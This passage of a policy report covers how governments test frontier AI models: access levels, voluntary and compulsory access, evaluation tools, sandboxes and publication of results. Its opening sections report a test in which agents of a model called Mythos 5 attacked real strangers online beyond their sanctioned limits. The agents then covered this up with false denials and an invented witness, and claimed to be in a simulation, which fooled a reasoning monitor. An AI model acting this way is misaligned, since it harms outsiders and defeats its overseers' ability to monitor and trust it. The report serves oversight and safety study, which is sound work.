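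### A dangerous tendency or a faulty set-up?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed the people who designed the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" once he learned that the agents had open internet access and no filters. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more worried about the models. He argued that companies still can't prevent such behaviour, even though they have enormous financial reasons to do so.

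The set-up clearly mattered, since the July incident could not have happened without internet access and the Astra simulation suggests that one clear rule would have prevented most attacks of this kind. But the institute gave all seven models the same access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined. Something about Mythos 5 must explain part of the difference. It may be more skilled as well as more willing to break rules. The nine runs are not independent evidence, however, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left.

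Mitchell's explanation also fits some of the actions better than others. Human hackers trick people into running harmful code, so we might expect a model asked to hack to try it. The explanation less easily accounts for the cover-up, in which the agent answered a public warning with false denials and an invented witness.

The institute can't yet be certain whether the agent thought the people were real. Malicious code does the same damage either way, but the answer matters for predicting what a model will do in an ordinary job. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in an exercise should be safe in ordinary work, unless it can persuade itself that the work is an exercise. Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 sometimes reasons in roughly this way.

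The accident is best explained by both the opportunity the institute created and a real tendency in Mythos 5 to take it. The tendency was narrow, since the agents pursued only the goal they had been given. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could turn against people for reasons of its own, but good evidence that an agent can escape human control while doing its assigned job.

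The institute stressed that its test conditions differed from those of public use. This is true of GPT-5.6 Sol but less reassuring about Mythos 5 because, according to iTnews, Anthropic's invited customers also receive Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

### Has testing become a source of risk?

A test can be more dangerous than ordinary use when it gives the strongest models a hard goal, switches off their filters and connects them to the internet. Unlike participants in uplift trials, the people the agents contacted in July had not agreed to take part, and their main protection was their own caution.

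The institute replied that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, and that it was better to find it in a controlled evaluation before more capable models are in wide use. It also warned that agents with special access inside AI companies could cause similar harm. Stopping the tests would not remove that danger, and the first sign of it might then appear at a company with less reason to publish what happened.

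This is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't justify how the institute ran this test. The evaluation was hardly "controlled", since agents contacted strangers for up to three days without the testers' knowledge. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but also thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

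The September simulation also showed that the institute could study this tendency without a connection to the real internet. Deciding whether to cut off access is harder in tests of hacking ability, because a sealed network can lower scores. The institute has since changed its security and now wants testers to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its own incidents. Monitors that watch an agent live and can block its actions reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

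## How governments get access to models

Before a company releases a model, a government can test it only with the company's consent or under a law that compels access. Even with access, testers who can only type in questions and read the answers can't run some of the most useful tests.

### What testers need, and what it lets them measure

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time to test it.

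With "black-box" access, testers send requests and read the replies. This is enough to test safeguards if the usual filters are on. To measure dangerous abilities, testers need the developer to switch off the filters or supply a version without refusal training. Developers can also show testers the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether the model can't answer or won't.

"Grey-box" access also gives testers a partial view of the model's workings and lets them train the model on their own data. This training can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, as it did in the UK institute's auditing game.

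Developers can also give testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives one particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries. Testers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but with the token probabilities they could calculate its likelihood directly. The method is less useful for long answers, which a model can word in many ways.

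With "white-box" access, testers can see and change everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give the most accurate results. But by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, so the evidence for it comes from experiments with open models. The auditing game supports it only modestly, since the blue team could look inside the models and still did badly.

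Internal company documents help testers interpret what they find. Testers can use a list of training topics to decide which abilities to look for, and they can compare their results with the company's own test reports to see whether either side missed something. Companies often share much less. In one case, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

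Time is often the main limit on these evaluations. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, enough for the institute's light tier of tests but not for thorough work. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum would still be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

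Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with filters off and reasoning visible | Training topics, the model's standing instructions, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
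| AL2 | Extra training, token probabilities, filter responses | Methods of internal tests, settings used in the released product | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Full view and control of the model's internals | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

They believe AL1 is the least that the Code requires. A one-week test therefore falls short of even the lowest level, however open the developer is in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes been very open, giving the British and American testers several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. A single label would hide the combination of deep access and little time, so a test report should separately describe the model access, the information provided and the time allowed.

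Wider access also has drawbacks for developers. A tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without refusals, and company staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". The July accident showed that an unfiltered model can also harm outsiders while a tester is running it.

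### Access by agreement

The voluntary route to access began at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's last day, records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that testing should happen both before and after deployment, and governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations take place. But the statement didn't oblige any company to provide access to a model, and it didn't set a minimum for how much access or time evaluators should get.

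In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out how it would get access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

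This access led to two joint tests that autumn. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and Anthropic received the findings before the release. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking puzzles, one puzzle fewer than the best older model, which solved 35%. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best older model.

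On most of the biology research questions, the model scored well below human experts. When the American testers gave it software for analysing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. A team with only enough time to test the model without this software would have reached a more reassuring conclusion.

The other test, of OpenAI's o1, covered the same areas except safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff ran practice tasks, adjusted the prompts, and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. They then ran the full tests, fixed more problems, and ran everything again. On the easiest of UK AISI's hacking tasks, o1 still did worse than the best older model, solving 79% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 90%. The faults in the early version could explain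 this. If so, the score is a poor guide to the model OpenAI released. Testing early gives developers more time to act on the results but makes it more likely that the model will change afterwards.

More attempts would probably not have helped much. o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts on the American puzzles, and it solved only 45% of them when given ten attempts at each. The testers thought clearer conclusions would need more time, more resources and a wider range of agent designs.

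In May 2026, the US center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then, NIST reported, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In the announcement, NIST didn't say that developers always supplied such versions, or mention any right to train the models or a minimum testing period.

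### When a company declines

A company that declines to give the government access before release breaks no law. The government can still test the model after release, but only as an ordinary customer, with the filters on and limits on how many requests it can send. The results may badly understate the model's abilities, and they come too late to influence the release.

Governments can also pressure developers to provide access. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House publicly urged Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review, as other leading developers had done. By August, Meta was reportedly in staff-level talks with the government about testing, but CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* said the White House had not confirmed whether any company had agreed to submit a model under its new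 scheme.

The US government's restriction of Anthropic's models in June was much tougher. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* describes how Lutnick used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The government let selected partners back in after two weeks and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. It had imposed them because of a jailbreak, not because Anthropic had refused a test, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for weeks has a strong reason to cooperate with testers. An export control can't replace a test, though, because it stops people from using a model without giving the government access to it.

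### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary route to model access, limited to hacking. The order, published in full in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the final decision, while the NIST director has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary.

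The agencies also had to design a framework with developers. It would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the European Code's minimum. But the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and a public release may come later. The government could also use some of its early access for purposes other than measurement. Another part of the order is meant to get covered models to hospitals, banks and utilities that need help with cyber defence.

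The order creates no mandatory licence, and developers hand over models voluntarily, but the government can label a model without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA makes its decision "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order's text largely supports him, since agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and nobody has a right to enforce the order in court. But the label has few direct consequences under the order, and Koopman's objection would be much stronger if later rules attached penalties or restrictions to it.

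The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Its staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that outsiders did not know whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. Officials also told the US center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

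Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since publishing them could help both hackers and developers who want to train for the test, but secrecy about the rules of access is harder to justify. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA tests models with filters off, how long it actually has to test them, or what happens when a developer disagrees with the result. If the agency announced that a model was not covered, the public would learn very little about that model's abilities.

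### Models that never leave the company

The America First Policy Institute broadly supports the order but argues that it misses the most capable models. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. The 30-day access period applies only to models that developers plan to release, so a company could keep a powerful model for its own research without the government ever testing it.

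The order lets developers ask about models "under development" but doesn't say at what stage they should ask. The US center had already tested several unreleased models, so the America First Policy Institute overstates its case when it calls such models "entirely unknown" to the government. Its main point still holds, because the center tested them only when the developer agreed.

This gap matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Criminals can't use a model that stays inside a company unless they steal it or have help from an employee, but an agent that writes code or runs experiments inside the company could cause harm without an outside attacker, as the UK institute warned after its own accident. The America First Policy Institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to internal models, requiring access to them, or requiring regular reports on what they can do. Reports would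 take the least effort but provide the weakest evidence, because the companies would still be testing their own models.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the plan as keeping the US on a path of self-regulation. Good audits could include access to internal models, but this would again depend on the companies' cooperation.

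### Compulsory access in the European Union

In May 2026 the European Commission still had to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were travelling to San Francisco to make the request, more than a month after the UK institute had published its tests of the model.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand access to a model and restrict its sale in the EU. Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual global revenue, whichever is higher.

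The Commission has so far used these powers cautiously. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the AI Office asked both companies for more information in October, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month. By then, there was no public sign that the Commission had compelled a test of any model or fined a developer.

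An investigation may also face a legal dispute. The incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If they are right, the EU would have a gap much like the American one, with strong powers over models on the market but weak powers over what happens before release.

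### Which route gives better evidence?

Almost all the published evidence from government tests of closed models comes from voluntary access. This access is often extensive, because developers that want useful feedback supply unfiltered versions and help fix technical problems. It can also be fast, as when the UK institute published its findings on Mythos within a week of Anthropic's announcement. The Commission, by contrast, spent the autumn exchanging letters about incidents from the summer.

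The main weakness of voluntary testing is that developers choose which models to submit. If eight of ten new models had reassuring results, a government would still know little about the other two, however good the tests were. A legal right of access could solve this problem if it covered all the models that mattered and the regulator had enough skilled staff to use it.

Forcing developers to provide access could make the evidence worse in other ways. A reluctant developer could do the bare minimum, for instance by handing over a poorly documented version with tool faults like those in the early o1. That would satisfy the law, but the scores would be too low. Fines may also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic published the incidents over which they may now face an investigation, and another company might decide not to disclose its own. A duty to report serious incidents, with a larger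 penalty for hiding one, would weaken the incentive to keep quiet.

The most promising arrangement is probably voluntary cooperation backed by a legal right to access, so that testers keep the developers' help but can still test a model if its developer refuses. The right would have to be specific, and should cover versions without filters, permission to train the model, and at least 20 working days of access before release. If the law only required "appropriate" access, the regulator and the developer could still be arguing about what that meant when the model went on sale.

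## Tools, secure facilities and shared methods

Once testers have access to a model, they need software that runs every test the same way and machines that can contain an agent. For some subjects, they also need colleagues with security clearance. To compare results between countries, testers have to agree on methods.

### One test in Inspect

Nobody can repeat a test without a record of its prompt, tools and limits. The UK institute built a software framework, Inspect, to solve this problem and released the code in April 2024. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, hamel.dev's summary of a talk about the framework, the institute uses it for nearly all its automated tests, and developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted it. Users can run almost any benchmark with a single command.

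AISI calls each Inspect evaluation a task. A task combines a dataset of problems, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that grades the answers. In a small capture-the-flag example from AISI's guide, the solver is an agent instructed to explore a computer system and find the flag. The model repeatedly reasons about what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. It has two tools, a command line and a to-do list. Its commands run inside a container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and programs, so that a bad command shouldn't damage anything outside it.

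When the agent finds a possible flag, it submits an answer. The scorer passes the answer if it contains the correct flag, and the agent can try up to three times. Inspect saves a log of the run, and testers can read the transcript in a log viewer.

Small settings like these can change a score a lot. If each submission had an independent 40% chance of being right, the agent would pass 78% of the time with three submissions and 40% with one. The scoring rule is reliable when the flag is a long random string, but if the right answer were "yes", an agent could pass by writing "yes or no". For open questions, testers can have a second model judge the answers instead.

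The UK AI Security Institute has since released more tools. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Transect helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. The institute says another tool, optstop, saves computing power by continuing a test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough. If testers want a standard error of 5 percentage points on each task, they need 100 runs for a task that the model solves half the time, but only 19 for one that it solves 95% of the time.

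A repeatable test can still be wrong. If most governments and developers use the same framework, a fault in it could distort all their results in the same way, and they wouldn't find it by comparing results. Publishing the code is the best protection because it lets anyone look for faults.

### Keeping agents contained

The container in the example is a simple sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, usually separates the agent from its host more strongly. Testers can also restrict which outside addresses the agent can contact.

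The AI Security Institute advised in August 2025 that more capable models and higher-stakes tests need more secure sandboxes. At the time, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests of whether they could escape on purpose. In March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of agents' ability to escape.

The July 2026 accident showed a limit of this approach. AISI had put the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems, but the virtual machines did not protect outsiders whom the agents could reach over the internet.

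The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the accident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. Several teams had worked on the changes with support from the NCSC:

- They tightened the controls on internet access.
- They added monitoring that watches a test as it runs. The plan in August was for it to flag or block actions outside the task.
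- They reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Under the August plan, testers would assume that a capable model may overstep its task, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the intended solution works.

The institute called this the first phase of the work, and "most" testing does not mean all testing. It had also planned for METR to review the accident independently, but in August the two were still settling the review's scope. Until someone outside the institute checks the new controls, the public has only the institute's word that they work. The Zero Energy results from December suggest that difficult hacking tests with filters off had restarted by then.

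Other governments drew similar lessons. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US center wrote with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. For instance, organisations should notify the government, and should verify and strengthen their containment before restarting the agents.

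The document's definition of an incident is usefully broad, covering significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise "explicit or implicit" limits on its task. Testers therefore can't dismiss an attack on strangers just because no rule forbade it. This matters because the British agents had no rules about their conduct online.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The UK institute's simulation with GPT-6 Astra supports the warning, since an explicit ban on internet access prevented most violations but not all.

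### Cleared staff and classified systems

Some tests need knowledge that the testers can't publish or discuss with most of their colleagues. A nuclear weapons specialist, for example, may be able to tell whether a model's answer gives away a real secret, but can't explain the judgement to someone without clearance.

The US center is too small to employ specialists in every field, so it relies on those at other agencies. In November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security (including the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories) and the National Institutes of Health. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional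 military uses. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and try to break through models' safeguards. By May 2026 the group included more than ten agencies.

In March 2026, NIST (2026) described the center as the government's "central hub" for testing models. Three months later, Executive Order 14409 made the security agencies responsible for classified measurement of hacking ability, probably for practical reasons. A good test of whether a model knows a secret attack method has to contain that method, and the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The NSA has classified networks, cleared staff and long experience of how real intrusions work.

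The NSA and CISA already belonged to TRAINS, so the order mainly changed who leads. The new arrangement should produce more realistic hacking tests, but it has two drawbacks. The NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks, so it may want to use the same abilities that it measures. And different offices may now test a model's hacking and biology skills, although one attacker could use both. The second problem should be easier to manage because the center and the NSA still work together, as the joint guidance on incidents shows.

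### Common methods between countries

Two countries that test the same model may get different scores because their prompts, budgets or marking differ. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists partly to remove these differences. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

The network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the UK would coordinate the network. The new name also suits members that disagree about which risks matter, because they can all support better measurement.

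In July 2025, the network published a joint exercise aimed at improving methods for testing agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Running the same test can reveal differences in how institutes interpret the same instructions, which a written standard would miss.

In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what members agreed on. Testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should check quality even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain their results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

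These principles are sensible, but members don't always follow them, as the gaps in the UK institute's account of its virology trial show.

The members also listed five open questions. Three institutes offered answers in July, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

| Open question in February | Proposed answer in July |
|---|---|
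| What should testers prioritise? | France: decide which results would change someone's next step, start with light tests, and go deeper if they show a signal |
| What should testers share? | Canada: share aims and methods, but withhold weapons and hacking data and details of jailbreaks |
| How should testers assess whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: build realistic environments, measure how the system reached a result as well as the result, and combine marking by rules, models and people |
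| Should tests use risk models? | No paper in the July set |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper in the July set |

The question about risk models is the most important one for judging catastrophic risk. Without a risk model, two countries could agree on an exact score and still disagree about whether it indicated danger. Tests of dangerous abilities should therefore have a risk model. Some members correctly objected that not all tests measure risk, and those that don't, such as public benchmarks of general ability, should be exempt. The network's next guidance will focus on agents, where a shared account of the harm would be especially useful.

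### Helping others to test

A public body with a hundred or so technical staff can't test everything, so both countries also help outsiders run tests. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook to make testing easier for others. The playbook includes parts of the system the institute had spent two years building for its own tests. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools, and that British officials often helped other countries set up similar bodies. They also warn that the institute's access to unreleased models is under threat. The tools would still be useful without that access, because testers can use them on open-weight models and on products already on sale.

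The institute has paid outsiders too. In November 2024 it launched a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities and for software that helps models work as agents. A bounty suits this work because it pays for results, and people the institute would never have thought to hire may have good ideas for tests. The institute has also given grants, mostly for AI safety research rather than tests. One scheme offered up to £200,000 per project and made 20 awards in 2025. Another, the Alignment Project, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million.

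The US center relies more on partnerships. Its agreements with METR, RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities give it access to private benchmarks, among other benefits. More than 290 organisations also take part through a NIST consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium dropped "safety institute" from its name in May and now also promotes American AI technology. Member companies may have useful expertise, but they also have an interest in which tests become standard.

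The center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. NIST says the agreement will support testing during procurement for USAi, the GSA's AI platform for federal workers. Procurement could give testers leverage without a new law, because the government can refuse to buy a model that a company won't let it test. That leverage would be strongest over companies that want federal customers, and it would not apply to models that developers never sell. A buyer is also likely to care more about whether a model is accurate and secure in office work than whether it could help build a weapon.

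### Open, secret and realistic tests

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, but outsiders can't check private ones. As a compromise, the UK institute publishes its software and keeps many of its questions private. This lets others check how the scoring works, but not whether the questions are good. Testers could also publish old questions once they have replaced them, except those that would help an attacker.

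When a model runs on the developer's servers, the tester's private questions pass through those servers, and testers usually rely on the developer's promise not to store the questions. *Position* (2025) argues that outside testing needs to protect the privacy of both the developer and the tester, and that existing methods do too little to protect the tester.

One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer puts in its model, the evaluator puts in its questions, and neither sees what the other put in. In 2024 the UK institute tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for private computation. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the test used only public material, including GPT-2, a small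 model from 2019.

The first trial with real confidential material took place in August 2026. Singapore's institute and the auditing organisation AVERI each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that neither tester could see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined says the answers were also hidden from Google.

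The trial shows that the method works on a commercial model, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud service. Testers therefore still depended on Google's engineering, though they could check the set-up cryptographically. Hiding the weights also rules out tests that look inside the model. The method is best suited to question sets, where leaks do the most damage and testers don't need deeper access.

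The US center signed its own research agreement with OpenMined in March. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security, intellectual property and data protection as possible reasons to keep test material confidential. If the research succeeds, the center could test American models without exposing its questions to cloud operators.

Enclaves don't resolve the conflict between realism and containment. Testers who cut off the internet can recover some realism by supplying copies of common tools and manuals, or by simulating websites, as the UK institute did with Astra. But a capable model may detect the imitation and behave differently, which matters more in a test of behaviour than in a test of skill. For most hacking tests, a sealed network with plenty of tools is the better choice, because a score that is somewhat too low does less harm than an attack on an outsider's system.

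## What is published and what governments do with the results

Neither the UK institute nor the US center can order anyone to act on a test result, so their influence depends on who learns the results and what they do with them. In 2026, the UK institute began publishing results on individual models within days of each model's announcement, while officials in Washington told the US center to stop publishing its assessments.

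### The British results become public

For its first two years, the UK institute shared its results mainly with the government and the companies whose models it tested. The few exceptions included the joint reports with the Americans on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. The first Trends Report came out on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called it the first clear, evidence-based view that the UK had given of the most advanced models, and said it would be published regularly.

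According to the announcement, the report covers only what models did in controlled tests. It makes no policy recommendations or predictions, and it doesn't assess the risks AI poses in the real world today.

The government was less careful with individual findings. In its announcement, it described an expert-level hacking task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", but the institute reserves that level for tasks that need more than ten. The government also said models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been out of their reach, although the institute had not reported how many novices would have succeeded without a model. These changes are small, but far more people will read a press release, or a news story based on one, than the report behind it.

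The announcement also said that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the institute's tests. Seven months later, agents in one of the institute's tests attacked real people. The statement may have been true at the time, but it could cover only behaviour that testers had noticed.

The press release did not name any models or companies. Results for unnamed models are good enough for a minister who wants to know how fast the technology is moving, but a bank deciding how quickly to fix its software needs to know what a particular model can do and who can get it. The institute's 2026 reports on single models were much more useful for that. Because the institute produced them quickly, some results were provisional, such as those on the safeguards on Fable 5, which it had tested only briefly.

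### Who used them

The clearest use of the British results is in advice on cyber defence, such as the NCSC's warning on the day of the Zero Energy results. The test probably affected the urgency of this advice more than its content.

Companies also publish some of the results in system cards, the documents they release with each major model to describe it and the tests it went through. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the US center. This suggests that the UK institute was finding more, but the comparison is rough. The US center may have reported weaknesses that the companies left out, either by their own choice or at the center's request.

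The developer decides what goes into a system card, so the cards are an incomplete substitute for a government report. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra did include the institute's unflattering results on how often the model exceeded the limits of its task. The cards show that the institute's findings reached the companies, but they are weaker evidence that any finding changed a decision to release a model.

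Transformer also argued that the institute had more influence within its own government than the US center had, partly because of its ties to the NCSC and, through Jade Leung, to the prime minister. Outsiders can't easily check this kind of influence, and it can disappear when one person changes jobs.

### The order to stop publishing in the US

The Wall Street Journal reported the American halt on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed his order on classified testing. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told the center to stop. The center was expected to continue testing and to share its results within the government.

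The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials believed that Trump's order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not address this directly, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The center had already become less visible in May, when the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation.

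Security is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a description of which weapon-making step a model makes easier. It is a weaker reason to withhold a general statement that a model can break into networks. The UK institute kept publishing such statements about American models throughout the halt, so the center could not keep that information from attackers by withholding its own statements.

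Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within the month. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces his letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and asked only that the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

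Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He cited reports that the center's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, contrary to Trump's AI Action Plan. He also asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the web pages and the changes of director by 1 September.

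Both men's arguments relied heavily on competition with China. This was probably good politics, since it gave the administration a reason to publish that fitted its own aims. But the argument is much stronger for publishing results on Chinese models than on American ones, where the halt matters more for catastrophic risk.

### Did publication really stop?

In November, the Associated Press story on ABC News said that the center "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's website contradicts this if we take it literally. NIST lists five items from the center that are more recent than the reported order:

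| Item | When | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | July 2026 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 or after | Assessment of a Chinese model |
| Practices for handling incidents | Autumn 2026 | Guidance |
| Draft on measuring uplift | 24 November 2026 | Guidance |

The last item came out after the Associated Press story, but the assessments of Chinese models did not. The story itself contains a narrower version of the claim, that the center stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed. If those systems were American, the two sources agree. (The story also dates the first questions from Congress to August, but Budd had written in June.)

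An exception for Chinese models is consistent with the security reason. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so a report on it reveals little to an attacker. The exception also suits a department that wants to promote American products. The published record alone can't show which reason mattered more.

The halt took away little, because the center was already publishing very little about American models. The most recent assessment of a single American model on NIST's list is from 2024. Since then, American models had appeared mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. The public had seen only a handful of the center's 40 or more evaluations. The June order made this practice a rule, which prevented the center from publishing more just when models like Mythos made the results more important to outsiders.

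### Three leaders in four months

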